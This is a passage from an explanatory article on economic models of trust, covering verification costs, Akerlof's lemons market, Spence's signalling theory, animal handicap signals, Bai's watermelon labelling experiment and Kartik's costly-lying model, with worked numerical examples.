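# Economic accounts of trust: the cost of falsehood and the cost of checking

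## Trust as acting on an unchecked claim

In economics, trust means acting on a claim or promise without checking it, when one would lose if it were false. A buyer who pays for a used car on the seller's word trusts the seller, and an employer who hires on the basis of a CV without ringing the university trusts the applicant. Economists have formally modelled such situations since about 1970, and much of what they have learned depends on the cost of passing off a false claim and the cost of checking whether a claim is true.

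The sender makes a claim and knows whether it is true, and the receiver has to decide whether to act on it. A sender's trustworthiness is the likelihood that their claims are true and that they keep their promises. Trust is the receiver's response to that trustworthiness, and receivers make mistakes, turning away honest strangers and believing practised swindlers.

The cost of falsehood is everything a sender expects to pay for a false claim. It includes the forgery cost (the expense of producing a convincing fake), penalties, a lost reputation, lost ties and the discomfort many people feel when they lie. Each is counted at its average, so a fine of 1,000 that falls on one liar in ten amounts to 100 per lie. Verification cost is what the receiver, or someone acting for the receiver, spends to find out whether a claim is true, such as a mechanic's fee or an afternoon of phone calls.

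*The Trust Paradox*, by the economist Harvey James (2001), describes a game in which one person chooses whether to trust another, who can then honour or exploit that trust. With numbers in place of his letters, suppose that Ann and Bob each gain 20 if she trusts him and he honours her trust. If he exploits it, he gains 50 and she loses 80. If she distrusts him, she gains and loses nothing. Whenever Ann trusts Bob, he does better by exploiting her. Ann can see this, so she distrusts him, and both go without the 20 they could have had. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their behaviour, given what the other does.

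Economists usually solve this problem by changing Bob's incentives. In one of James's variants, Ann pays to observe what Bob does and to prove it to a third party, who punishes him for exploiting her. If the punishment costs Bob more than the extra 30 he would get by cheating, and monitoring costs Ann less than the 20 she would gain, honest dealing also becomes an equilibrium.

James's paradox is that this solution seems to remove the trust it was meant to explain. If Ann deals with Bob because he would lose more than he gained by cheating, she is no longer exposed to his choice, and "trust" meant accepting that exposure. Other scholars use the word "assurance" for situations like this, where cheating is impossible or would not pay. A shopkeeper who holds the goods until the bank confirms the payment has assurance and needs no opinion of the customer. Yamagishi and Yamagishi separated assurance-based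 trust from general trust in 1994. *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games evidencing European-Japanese differences in trust and cooperation* explains that assurance-based trust suits relationships of high social certainty, in which people expect to meet again.

Trust and assurance are distinct in principle but hard to separate in practice. Few penalties deter everyone, so a receiver who relies on them usually still runs some risk. An onlooker who sees a buyer pay without checking also cannot tell whether the buyer relied on the seller's character or on the seller's fear of a lawsuit. An account of trust based on the cost of falsehood therefore explains much assurance as well. Some psychologists doubt that trust between people is a calculation at all, a view that *Trust Versus Rationality* develops.

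### Accept, check or refuse

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treated acting on someone's word as a bet, and considered how sure the receiver must be before taking it. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the manager of the Norwegian department at Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, and the yard had its money within about three minutes, without anyone signing a contract.

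Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the receiver's gain from acting on a true claim, and L the loss from acting on a false one. Coleman's rule is to place trust when the odds that the claim is true, p/(1−p), are greater than L/G. Hambros stood to lose £200,000. Coleman puts no figure on the future business it hoped to win, but if that was worth £10,000, the manager needed odds better than 20 to 1, or a probability above about 95 per cent. Coleman uses the same rule to explain why bankers want so much information, which moves their estimate of p away from the critical point where the decision could go either way.

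James (2001), *On the Reliability of Trusting*, points out that Coleman's receiver either trusts or walks away, whereas people who do not trust can insure themselves, sue or keep watch. He therefore gave an employer the option of paying to monitor a worker. Adding this kind of check to Coleman's bet gives the receiver three choices: trust, walk away or check. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals the truth, so a receiver who checks goes ahead only when the claim is true. With G = 20, L = 80 and c = 4, the payoffs are as follows.

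| Choice | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 20 | −80 | pG − (1−p)L = 100p − 80 |
| Check first | 16 | −4 | pG − c = 20p − 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting a claim unchecked is at least as good as checking it when the expected loss from accepting, (1−p)L, is at most the cost of checking, c. Accepting must also be at least as good as refusing, which requires pG to be at least (1−p)L, as in Coleman's condition. If either condition fails, the receiver checks when pG exceeds c and otherwise refuses.

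With these numbers the receiver accepts without checking when p is at least 0.95, checks when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and refuses when p is below 0.2. At p = 0.9, for instance, accepting is worth 10 on average and checking is worth 14. The option of checking raises the threshold for trust from 0.8, where Coleman's condition alone would put it, to 0.95.

Cheaper checking makes trust rarer, if p stays the same. If the cost of a check falls from 4 to 1, the receiver accepts unchecked only from p = 0.9875. The receiver can also deal with far more doubtful senders, since checking is now worthwhile from p = 0.05 instead of 0.2. There are fewer refusals and more deals, but a smaller share of the deals rests on trust. If a check instead costs GL/(G+L) or more, which is 1,600/100 = 16 here, checking is not strictly the best choice at any p, and the decision reduces to Coleman's bet.

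Many checks are imperfect. In James's model, the monitoring employer catches a shirking worker only some of the time. Suppose that the check costing 4 catches only half of all false claims. The receiver then accepts a claim unchecked when p is at least 0.9, checks it when p is between about 0.73 and 0.9, and refuses it when p is lower. A check this poor helps only with senders who are already fairly credible, because half of the false claims get through and each one costs the receiver 80.

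If people follow Coleman's rule and their expectations are right on average, they should trust more often where trust pays better. Kaehler and Bolle (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, looked for this pattern across published trust experiments and could not confirm it. They did find it in their own experiment, which varied the payoffs over a wider range. So the rule has some support as a description of how people respond to stakes, but not enough to rely on for small differences.

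The rule also takes p as given, so it leaves out what determines p. In James's model, workers differ in how much they dislike breaking a promise. An unwatched worker does the job if that dislike outweighs the effort saved by shirking, and p is the share of such workers in the pool. Watching workers raises the share who do the job, so checking changes how often people lie as well as how often they get away with it. Prices can also change p, as they do in the best-known model in this field.

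### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000, and a car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, selling every car to a buyer would create an average of 500 units of value per car.

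Sellers can call any car excellent at no cost, whether or not it is. Economists call such a claim cheap talk. Buyers learn nothing from it, so all cars have to sell at one price.

If the price starts at 1,500, which is what a car of average quality is worth to a buyer, owners who value their cars at more than 1,500 keep them. The cars still on offer are worth an average of 750 to their owners, and a buyer values a car of that quality at 1,125. If the price drops to 1,125, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average falls to 562.5, and buyers will pay at most about 844. Each round cuts the price by a quarter, so the tenth price is about 113, and later prices are lower still.

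At any price P up to 2,000, owners offer only cars with q at or below P, so the average quality is P/2. The average car is worth 1.5 × P/2, or 0.75P, to a buyer. That is less than P, so nobody buys. At a price above 2,000, every owner wants to sell, but the average car is worth only 1,500 to a buyer. No cars are traded at any positive price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

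This is an extreme case of adverse selection, a term from insurance. When one side knows more than the other, the people most eager to trade at a given price are those whose cars or health are worse than the price assumes. Akerlof used the idea to explain why older Americans found it so hard to buy medical insurance in the years before his paper. As the premium rises, the healthiest applicants drop out, and those who remain cost more to insure. He cites a 1956 survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 per cent of those over 65.

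Whether trade collapses completely depends on how much more buyers value cars than owners do, and on the quality of the worst car. If quality starts at zero, trade survives only if buyers value cars at least twice as much as owners do. If the worst car had quality 500 instead, a price of 1,500 would hold, because the cars on offer would average 1,000 and buyers would value them at exactly 1,500. Only the owners of the best cars would stay out. If the worst car had quality 1,000, every car could sell. Adverse selection in a real market might therefore keep only the best cars off the market, or make sellers of good cars accept a discount, without ending trade altogether.

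If an inspection costing 100 can reveal quality, the nine cars in ten with q above 200 can be sold at a gain, because a sale creates 0.5q of value, which exceeds the fee. The rest don't sell, since the uninspected cars between 0 and 200 form a small lemons market that unravels in the same way. Net of fees, the gain averages 405 per car across the whole stock, against 500 if quality were visible for free. Of the missing 95, 90 is spent on inspections and 5 is the value lost on cars that never sell. At a fee of 500 only half the cars would trade, and at 1,000 none would.

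Inspection restores the trade, but the buyer relies on the inspector and still gives no weight to the owner's word. In Akerlof's account, merchants are people skilled at identifying quality, and those who can also guarantee it may earn up to the difference between what owners will accept and what buyers will pay.

Akerlof's model also shows that the harm done by liars includes lost honest trade as well as what cheated buyers lose, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". In his market nobody is cheated in the end, because nobody buys. The whole loss, 500 per car, falls on people who would have dealt honestly with each other.

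Akerlof saw the same mechanism in Indian credit markets, where large city banks lent at 6 to 10 per cent while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent. Despite this gap, he argued, a middleman who borrowed in the city to undercut the village lender would make a loss. The middleman would attract the borrowers whom the moneylender had turned away, because he had neither the moneylender's knowledge of the villagers nor his means of collecting debts. On this reading, borrowers paid part of the high rate for the moneylender's local knowledge, which outsiders could not easily acquire.

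*Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) models a lemons market in which some people have a distaste for misrepresentation. Their honesty makes trade more likely only if the market also meets a traceability condition that prevents arbitrage. Arbitrage might be a threat because a scrupulous owner of a bad car could sell it cheaply to someone with no scruples, who would then praise it to the next buyer.

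Akerlof listed some institutions that limit adverse selection. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad car from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. Licensing means a third party has checked a doctor's or barber's claim to skill. Buyers may also rely on costly signals, which cost truthful sellers less than they cost liars. Each of these raises the cost of falsehood or lowers the cost of checking, and their presence makes the lemons problem harder to find in data.

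### What used-car data show

The early tests found less adverse selection than the model might lead one to expect. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, studied an American auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Buyers could look over the outside of a car beforehand but could not drive it, and each car spent only about a minute and a half on the auction block. Genesove compared dealers who sell both new and used cars with dealers who sell only used ones, because the two groups differ in how readily they auction the cars they take in part exchange. A dealer who auctions most of them sells good ones too, so if buyers fear lemons, that dealer's cars should fetch more than identical-looking cars from a dealer who auctions only a few. Genesove found what he called weak evidence for this effect.

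An arbitrator at the auction could undo a sale if the seller had hidden a gross defect, such as failed brakes, or had not mentioned that the car used to be a taxi, provided the buyer complained within an hour. Genesove cites a 1983 comparison of two Chicago auctions five miles apart, in which prices averaged 3 per cent higher at the one where arbitration covered more kinds of defect. Dealers evidently paid more for protection against defects they could not see.

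*The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) uses a more direct measure of quality, the safety inspections that the Swiss canton of Basle-City required every three years and, in some circumstances, when a car was sold. Emons and Sheldon compared 5,333 inspections of cars from 1985. After allowing for mileage and other differences, they found that a privately sold car was 27 per cent more likely to have a defect than a car in for its routine check, while a car sold by a dealer was 10 per cent less likely to have one. Private sales accounted for only 165 of the inspections and dealer sales for 1,626, and they concluded that the lemons problem did not appear to be widespread.

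Bad cars can change hands more often even when buyers know their condition, because some people are happy to own a cheap car in poor condition. So Emons and Sheldon also looked for signs that buyers did not know about faults. A buyer who discovers a hidden fault will try to sell the car, and the longer someone owns a car, the fewer faults remain to discover. The chance of resale should then fall with the length of ownership, and in Basle it did. They also summarise Bond's work from the 1980s on American pickup trucks. Among trucks less than ten years old, it found no difference in maintenance between those bought new and those bought used. Among older trucks, those that had recently changed hands needed more repairs.

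Adams, Hosken and Newberry found no sign of adverse selection in Chevrolet Corvettes sold on eBay, even though one might most expect it in cars bought over the internet (reviewed in Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Durables and lemons*). Lewis (2011), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, offers a reason why online car markets can work. Sellers on eBay Motors volunteer details of a car on the auction page, and these are not cheap talk, because the page becomes a precise contract to deliver the car it shows at the closing price. Lewis found that these disclosures had an important effect on prices.

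The newest estimate is larger. *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses Danish registers that followed every car in the country, and its owner's income and wealth, from 1992 to 2009. It measures a "lemons penalty", the part of a car's fall in value that comes from buyers' fear of hidden faults rather than from wear. For an owner who sells after one year, the penalty is 12 per cent of the original price, on top of 19 per cent for ordinary depreciation, so a car bought for 20,000 would sell for 13,800 instead of 16,200. The penalty falls to 6 per cent after two years and is close to zero after eight or nine, according to the paper's summary.

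The Danish market survives because people also sell for reasons unrelated to the car's quality. A household that loses income may sell a good car because it needs cash, which raises the average quality of the cars for sale. The penalty is therefore smaller when incomes are less certain or credit is tighter. These figures depend on a model fitted to how long people keep their cars. The model has some support, since a version without hidden information predicted that households would switch to cheaper cars after a fall in income far more often than Danish households did.

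Together, the tests support Akerlof's mechanism but not his extreme result. Sellers of good cars lose some money because buyers can't see quality, most clearly in private sales and in the first years of ownership, but dealers, warranties and binding descriptions allow most of the trade to continue. Economists often generalise from cases like these that trust is high where liars lose a lot relative to what they gain and where checking is cheap. Akerlof's market fits the part about lying, since liars there lose nothing and nobody believes a seller. The part about checking is harder to support, because for any given rate of honesty cheap checking replaces trust, as the receiver's choice showed. It can raise trust only if it makes senders more truthful or lets a few people's checks protect everyone else.

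## Signals that are cheaper for the truthful than for liars

Claims cost little to make in Akerlof's market, so a truthful sender needs a signal, something a false sender would find too costly to copy. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when signals can separate truthful senders from false ones.

His example is a job market in which an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive applicants are. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. All can buy education, which in this model teaches nothing the employer values. A unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5, counting effort and time as well as fees.

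Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays wages to match. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they buy no education. A more productive applicant spends 0.75 to gain 1, so they buy exactly 1.5 units. The new staff's performance then confirms the employer's belief, and nobody has a reason to change. This is a separating equilibrium, in which truthful and false senders behave differently, so receivers can tell them apart.

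Spence had in mind people who, like job seekers, enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting. The cost of the signal has to make their claims credible, as a reputation would for a regular trader.

### What the truthful pay to be believed

Let B be the premium for being believed, and suppose each unit of the signal costs a truthful sender a and a liar b. A signal of s units keeps liars out if it costs them at least the premium, so b × s ≥ B. Truthful senders will buy it if it costs them less than the premium, so a × s < B. The smallest signal that keeps liars out is therefore B/b units, which costs truthful senders B × a/b. With B = 30 and a = 1, the results are as follows.

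| Liar's cost per unit (b) | Units needed | What a liar would pay | What the truthful pay | What the truthful keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The signal must always cost a liar 30, because lying would be worthwhile at any lower cost. The ratio a/b determines how much honest people have to spend to send a signal that costs liars that much. When b falls to equal a, the signal costs honest people the whole premium, so they gain nothing by sending it. Any signal that new technology makes easy to produce is at risk of this.

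The absolute cost of a unit doesn't affect total spending if senders can choose how many units to buy. If education became twice as expensive for everybody, applicants would need half as much of it and would spend the same. But doubling the premium, B, doubles what the truthful must spend.

The formula omits the receiver's verification cost because the receiver only has to look at the signal. This assumes the receiver can tell a real diploma from a forged one. If a fake that passes inspection costs 5, a liar can send the signal for 5, however hard the degree is to earn.

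The single-crossing condition requires that each extra unit of the signal cost liars more than it costs the truthful. The name comes from a graph with the size of the signal on one axis and pay on the other. For each type of sender, a line connects the combinations of signal and pay that the sender likes equally well. The liar's line is steeper, because a liar needs more extra pay to make up for each extra unit of the signal, so the two lines cross only once. Receivers can then offer a combination that truthful senders prefer to staying silent but liars do not.

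Spence pointed out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of 1 or 3 units, it could not work as a signal in his example. One unit would cost the less productive applicants no more than the extra wage, so it would not deter them, and three units would cost the more productive applicants 1.5 for a wage gain of 1.

Even when signals work, many equilibria are possible. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 units confirms the employer's belief. A productive applicant spends 0.55 to meet a threshold of 1.1 units and 0.95 to meet one of 1.9, but the employer learns the same thing in both cases. Spence used this to explain how groups with identical abilities can face different requirements. If employers form separate beliefs about men and women, they might ask for 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women, and experience would confirm both beliefs.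 Productive women would then spend more to earn the same wage, even if no employer were prejudiced.

### When liars can afford the signal

Many signals come in a fixed size that costs liars less than the premium. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 senders are truthful, with B = 30, a = 1 and b = 4 as before. Receivers pay nothing to senders without the signal, and pay each sender who shows it 30 times the share of truthful senders among all who show it. More liars show the signal until the payment falls to what the signal costs them.

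| Size of signal | Cost to a liar | Liars who send it | Payment for the signal | False-claim rate | What the truthful keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 6 | 800 | 6 | 80% | 4.5 |
| 3 units | 12 | 300 | 12 | 60% | 9 |
| 6 units | 24 | 50 | 24 | 20% | 18 |
| 7.5 units | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 22.5 |

With 1.5 units, truthful and false senders all send the signal, so receivers learn nothing from it. This is a pooling equilibrium. With 3 or 6 units the equilibrium is partly separating, because a sender without the signal is certainly false while a sender with it may be either. In that range, the false-claim rate among those who send the signal is 1 minus the ratio of the liar's cost to the premium. If the signal costs a forger 24 and the premium is 30, receivers should expect one in five of those who send it to be false. Truthful senders do better with the more expensive signal, because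 receivers pay more for it.

Whether truthful senders gain from signalling depends on how many liars there are. If nobody could signal, receivers would pay everyone the average, which is 6 when 200 of the 1,000 senders are truthful. Full separation leaves truthful senders with 22.5, so they gain 16.5. If 900 were truthful, the average would be 27, and separation would leave everyone worse off. Spence shows more generally that signalling can help truthful senders only if the share of liars is greater than a/b, which is a quarter here.

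Honest people cannot always opt out of a signal that harms them, because receivers who expect it will take its absence as a bad sign. Spence found equilibria in which every applicant buys education, although employers learn nothing about any applicant from it. If half the applicants are more productive and half are less productive, an employer who assumes the worst of anyone without a diploma can get every applicant to buy up to 0.5 units of education. This works even if education costs both groups the same, so a job requirement can last for years without helping an employer choose.

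### Must honest signals be costly?

Biologists met a similar problem in animal communication, where a weak male would gain by displaying like a strong one. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that displays such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they reduce the male's chance of survival. He later turned this idea, the handicap principle, into a general rule that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model persuaded most biologists that Zahavi was right.

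Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that only the false signal has to be costly. In their simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality, so none incurs any cost. In the formula above, a can be zero, making truthful signals free, as long as b is not zero.

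They also built smoother models with less drastic penalties, including one based on Grafen's own, and found that honest signals could still cost almost nothing, but only if the cost rises steeply just above the sender's true quality. Where it cannot, honest signals are costly. Measuring the costs that honest senders bear is therefore a poor test of the theory. Researchers need to find out what would happen to a sender who exaggerated, for instance by altering the signal experimentally.

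Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argued that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi. In that model, the same increase in display costs low-quality males more than high-quality males, which is Spence's condition, and males display in spite of the cost. Zahavi made the stronger claim that animals waste resources because the waste makes them credible. The critics are right about the mathematics. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of models that the cost to an honest sender can take any value, even a negative one, without affecting whether honesty is stable.

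Penn and Számadó add that differences in benefit can keep signals honest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one, so the same effort of begging may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that honest signals between relatives can be free, and that free signals leave all participants better off than the costly ones in earlier models.

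Lachmann and colleagues argue that whether an honest signal has to be costly depends on how easily receivers can check it. A male sparrow's dark bib indicates how well he fights and costs almost nothing to grow. Rivals can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen cannot check a peacock's genetic quality before mating, and by the time her offspring show it she cannot punish him, so the signal has to be costly for a poor-quality male. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims nobody can verify, and where the gain from deceit exceeds any likely punishment.

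This gives verification a role that it lacked in Spence's model. If receivers can check claims cheaply afterwards and punish liars, honest senders can make their claims at almost no cost and receivers can accept most of them unchecked. Receivers' mistakes bring back some of the cost, as Lachmann and colleagues note of birds that misread one another's bibs. Suppose receivers catch half of all liars but also wrongly punish one honest sender in fifty. To deter lying for a premium of 30, the penalty must be 60, and honest senders lose 1.2 each on average. This is B times a/b again, where a is now the chance that an honest sender is punished and b is the chance that a liar is punished.

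*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment on this dispute with 196 students in Budapest. In each round a sender of high or low quality chose between two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned money for giving the prize to high-quality senders and withholding it from low-quality ones, while every sender wanted the prize. In some games one symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other but cost high-quality senders only 200 more, which satisfies Spence's condition. In others it cost both types 1,500 more, and in the rest the two symbols cost the same. Separately, the experimenters varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the symbol, used it for free or received 100 for using it.

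The difference in cost between types had a much larger effect than the price to honest senders. Senders chose the symbol that matched their type 71 per cent of the time when Spence's condition held, 56 per cent when the extra cost was the same for both types, and 49 per cent when there was no extra cost. Whether high-quality senders paid, used the symbol for free or received money, the figure stayed between 57 and 60 per cent. But the experiment varied that price by only 200 forints in all, against differences of up to 1,500 in the other comparison, so it was a weak test of Zahavi's idea. The students also fell far short of full separation. Even under Spence's condition, receivers made the right decision only 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

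### Signs that are hard to mimic

Outside the laboratory, receivers often rely on signs that nobody produced to persuade them. In *Trust in Signs* (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta started from the fact that the qualities that make a person trustworthy are invisible. A receiver has to judge them from something observable, such as dress, accent or manner, and then decide whether the sign is genuine or the work of a mimic. Spence's condition applies directly, so a sign is good evidence of a quality if people who have the quality can display the sign easily and mimics would find it costly or impossible to do so.

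In their book *Streetwise*, Gambetta and fellow sociologist Heather Hamill studied how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York apply this. Drivers have a few seconds to decide whether a stranger is a passenger or a robber. Farnam Street (2019), a website about decision-making, summarises the book as saying that savvy drivers pick people up at well-lit corners and not in dark alleys, and that savvy passengers wait in safe places. A robber can wait under a street lamp too, but he is more likely to be seen or filmed getting into the taxi. An honest passenger only has to walk a short way to give this sign, while a robber who gives it may lose his freedom, so a is close to zero and b is large.

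Drivers often told Gambetta and Hamill that they went by "gut feelings" or "a sixth sense". The two sociologists expected to find a logic behind these judgments, including an intuitive use of signalling theory. Their evidence comes largely from drivers' own accounts, so it is better for identifying the signs drivers look for than for measuring how often those signs mislead them.

Drivers and passengers also fit a pattern that the anthropologist Cronk describes in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*. Hard-to-fake signals are favoured when two broad groups have conflicting interests but the individuals involved have converging ones. Drivers as a group have reason to fear strangers, but an individual driver and an honest passenger both want the journey. "Hard to fake" is a better description than "costly" here, since Cronk also points out that many honest signals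 are not costly and that many of the costs people bear have nothing to do with honesty.

Some signals are hard to fake because people have limited control over them. In the experiment behind *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), people who might receive money from other players recorded short videos, which those players watched before deciding whether to send any. Convincing smiles were hard to produce on demand, and players sent more money to people whose smiles they found convincing. But people playing for higher stakes also smiled more convincingly, which suggests that effort and incentives can improve a fake smile.

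In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), the equilibrium rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. The paper's examples include teenagers buying alcohol with fake driving licences.

### Labels on watermelons

Jie Bai's *Melons as Lemons* (2025) applies signalling theory to fruit stalls in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang. Sweet and bland watermelons look almost the same, and shoppers usually buy them whole. Bai measured the sweetness of 300 melons from 30 stalls with a meter. About 30 per cent scored 9 or less, which tastes plain, and 27 per cent scored 10.5 or more, which tastes sweet. Experienced sellers can judge a melon to some extent from its skin, its vine and the sound it makes when knocked. When Bai asked the 30 sellers and 150 shoppers to pick out the better melons, only the sellers' choices were sweeter than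 average.

Yet each stall sold one mixed pile at one price. Households said they would pay 28 per cent more on average for a premium pile, but 98 per cent thought no local seller was consistently better than the others. Sellers could have sorted their melons and charged more for the best ones, but shoppers had no reason to believe them.

In Bai's model a seller can buy a labelling machine, which costs the same for everyone. Skilled sellers can sort their melons, and unskilled sellers cannot. In Bai's illustrative numbers, a sorted melon is sweet 80 per cent of the time and an unsorted one 30 per cent of the time. If a sweet melon is worth 1, buyers who trust the label pay 0.5 extra. If they permanently stop paying this premium after one bad melon, an unskilled seller with the label can expect to collect about 0.7 in total, and a skilled one about 1.7 after subtracting the effort of sorting.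 Only skilled sellers therefore gain from buying a machine priced between those two figures.

The machine separates skilled from unskilled sellers only if buyers later find out which melons were bad. If they never did, the unskilled seller would gain 10 and the skilled seller only 8, because sorting takes effort. No price for the machine could then attract skilled sellers and keep out the others. A signal that costs everyone the same can work only because truthful sellers keep the premium for longer.

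Bai recruited 60 sellers for the experiment in the summer of 2014, each in a separate market. In 40 randomly chosen markets, sellers got a label with the words "premium watermelon", either a paper sticker or a mark cut into the rind by a laser machine costing about $8,000. Sellers in the other 20 markets got no label. In an earlier survey, shoppers were willing to pay 23 per cent more for a laser-labelled melon than for an ordinary one, but only 4.5 per cent more for one with a sticker, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of those asked why they would pay more for the laser label, 78 per cent said it was expensive and hard for low-quality sellers to forge.

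All sellers agreed to offer a premium pile and a normal pile for the first two weeks, after which they could do as they liked. Surveyors came each morning and labelled the premium pile free of charge. The sellers alone decided which melons went into it, and nobody checked the melons before labelling. Half the sellers in each group could also earn a weekly bonus of 100 yuan, about a day's profit, if melons surveyors picked from their premium pile scored at least 10.5 in both of that week's checks. Bai withdrew the bonus without warning after about five weeks. During the eight-week experiment, 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and how much they liked it.

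Most sellers without a label went back to a single pile as soon as they were free to, while most of those with a sticker or a laser label kept two. Among sellers with no bonus, premium melons averaged 9.7 on the sweetness scale with a sticker and about 0.7 more with a laser label. A difference of 0.5 is enough to taste. Sticker sellers' premium melons were not reliably better than the market average, and their normal melons were worse. According to Bai, some sticker sellers put stickers on everything except a few visibly bad melons.

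Laser-label sellers earned 30 to 40 per cent more profit than sellers with no label, through higher prices and larger sales, while sticker sellers earned no more than those with no label. The profit result is less secure than the quality result. Because there were so few sellers, Bai also applied two tests suited to small samples, which put the probability of seeing such a gain by chance at between 3 and 11 per cent, depending on the method.

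The bonus raised quality in both labelled groups. After it ended, laser-label sellers kept their quality up, while sticker sellers lost about two-thirds of their improvement. Bai reads this as a sign that the laser label had given sellers a reputation worth protecting. The contrast is suggestive, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a similar fall among laser-label sellers.

The diaries help explain why the labels worked so differently. Households that had enjoyed a seller's premium melons were much more likely to buy them again in the laser markets, but a good melon made little difference in the sticker markets. Bai fitted a model of learning to these purchases and estimated that households initially saw a 24 per cent chance that a laser-label seller was skilled, against 4 per cent for a sticker seller. After one good melon, these probabilities rose to about 40 and 9 per cent.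 A sticker seller who sorted carefully would therefore have waited a long time for any reward.

A year later, when Bai no longer supplied the laser labels, none of the 57 sellers the surveyors could find was separating melons by quality. Buying the machine made no sense for a stall, since Bai calculates that recovering its cost from an average summer profit of 4,226 yuan would take close to 12 years. That estimate appears to count the whole profit, so recovering the cost from the extra profit alone would take far longer.

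The experiment tested what happens when buyers believe that a signal is expensive. Because the labels were free, it did not test whether the price of a signal keeps out dishonest sellers. If the laser labels had stayed free and shoppers had found out, sellers might have started putting them on any melon, as some did with stickers. Bai makes the same point about renting out the machine, since any seller would buy a label that cost less than the premium it brought.

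The design also could not separate the effect of the stickers' low price from that of their bad reputation. Chinese shoppers had seen many forged quality certificates on stickers, and a cheap label without that history might have done better. Some shoppers may also have liked the laser label for its novelty. Bai argues that novelty alone would not explain why households responded to the quality of their earlier melons, or why sales grew faster for laser-label sellers who had the bonus than for those without it.

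Shoppers may also have taken the laser label for a supplier's brand, since all the stalls bought from the same wholesale market. Any reputation would then have been attached to the label, and the sellers would have lost it when the label disappeared. The company that invented the laser process later sold its own laser-labelled watermelons in several Chinese cities, where it could spread the cost of a machine over far more melons than one stall could sell.

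## Exaggeration and faked evidence when lying has a moderate cost

Most claims can be faked, but at some cost. A job applicant who stretches six months' experience to a year risks an awkward interview, and one who stretches it to ten years risks much more. Economists first studied the two extremes. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of cheap talk, lying costs nothing. In the theory of verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, people can keep quiet but cannot lie.

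The two theories make opposite predictions when senders always want to look as good as possible. Claims convey nothing if lying is free, as in Akerlof's car market, but all senders reveal their quality if lying is impossible. The best sender proves their quality, so receivers conclude that anyone who stays quiet is not the best. The next best sender then gains by proving their quality too, and the same reasoning applies down to the worst.

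*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) connects the two theories with a number, k, that measures how much a lie costs. Each further exaggeration costs more than the last. When k is zero, lying costs nothing, as in cheap-talk models, and as k grows without limit, lying becomes impossible.

### Why nearly everyone exaggerates

A simplified version of Kartik's main example shows the effect of a moderate lying cost. The truth, t, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the sender can claim any number, m, in the same range. The sender's payoff is the value the receiver believes, minus a lying cost of (k/2)(m − t)². With k = 10, exaggerating by 0.1 costs 0.05 and exaggerating by 0.2 costs 0.2.

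If everyone told the truth and receivers believed them, exaggerating by 0.01 would gain a sender 0.01 and cost only 0.0005. Everyone would therefore exaggerate a little, and receivers would learn to mark claims down. Senders would then have to exaggerate just to be seen as they are. Exaggeration would grow until the cost of raising a claim further, k(m − t) per unit, equaled the gain. If receivers subtract a fixed amount from every claim, each unit added to a claim raises their belief by one unit, so the two are equal when m − t = 1/k, or 0.1.

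Senders near the bottom exaggerate less. The worst sender has no one worse to be distinguished from, so it truthfully claims 0. Solving the same balance from that starting point gives an exaggeration of (1 − e^(−km))/k for a claim of m. With k = 10, the exaggeration is 0.063 for a claim of 0.1, 0.086 for a claim of 0.2 and nearly 0.1 for claims above 0.5.

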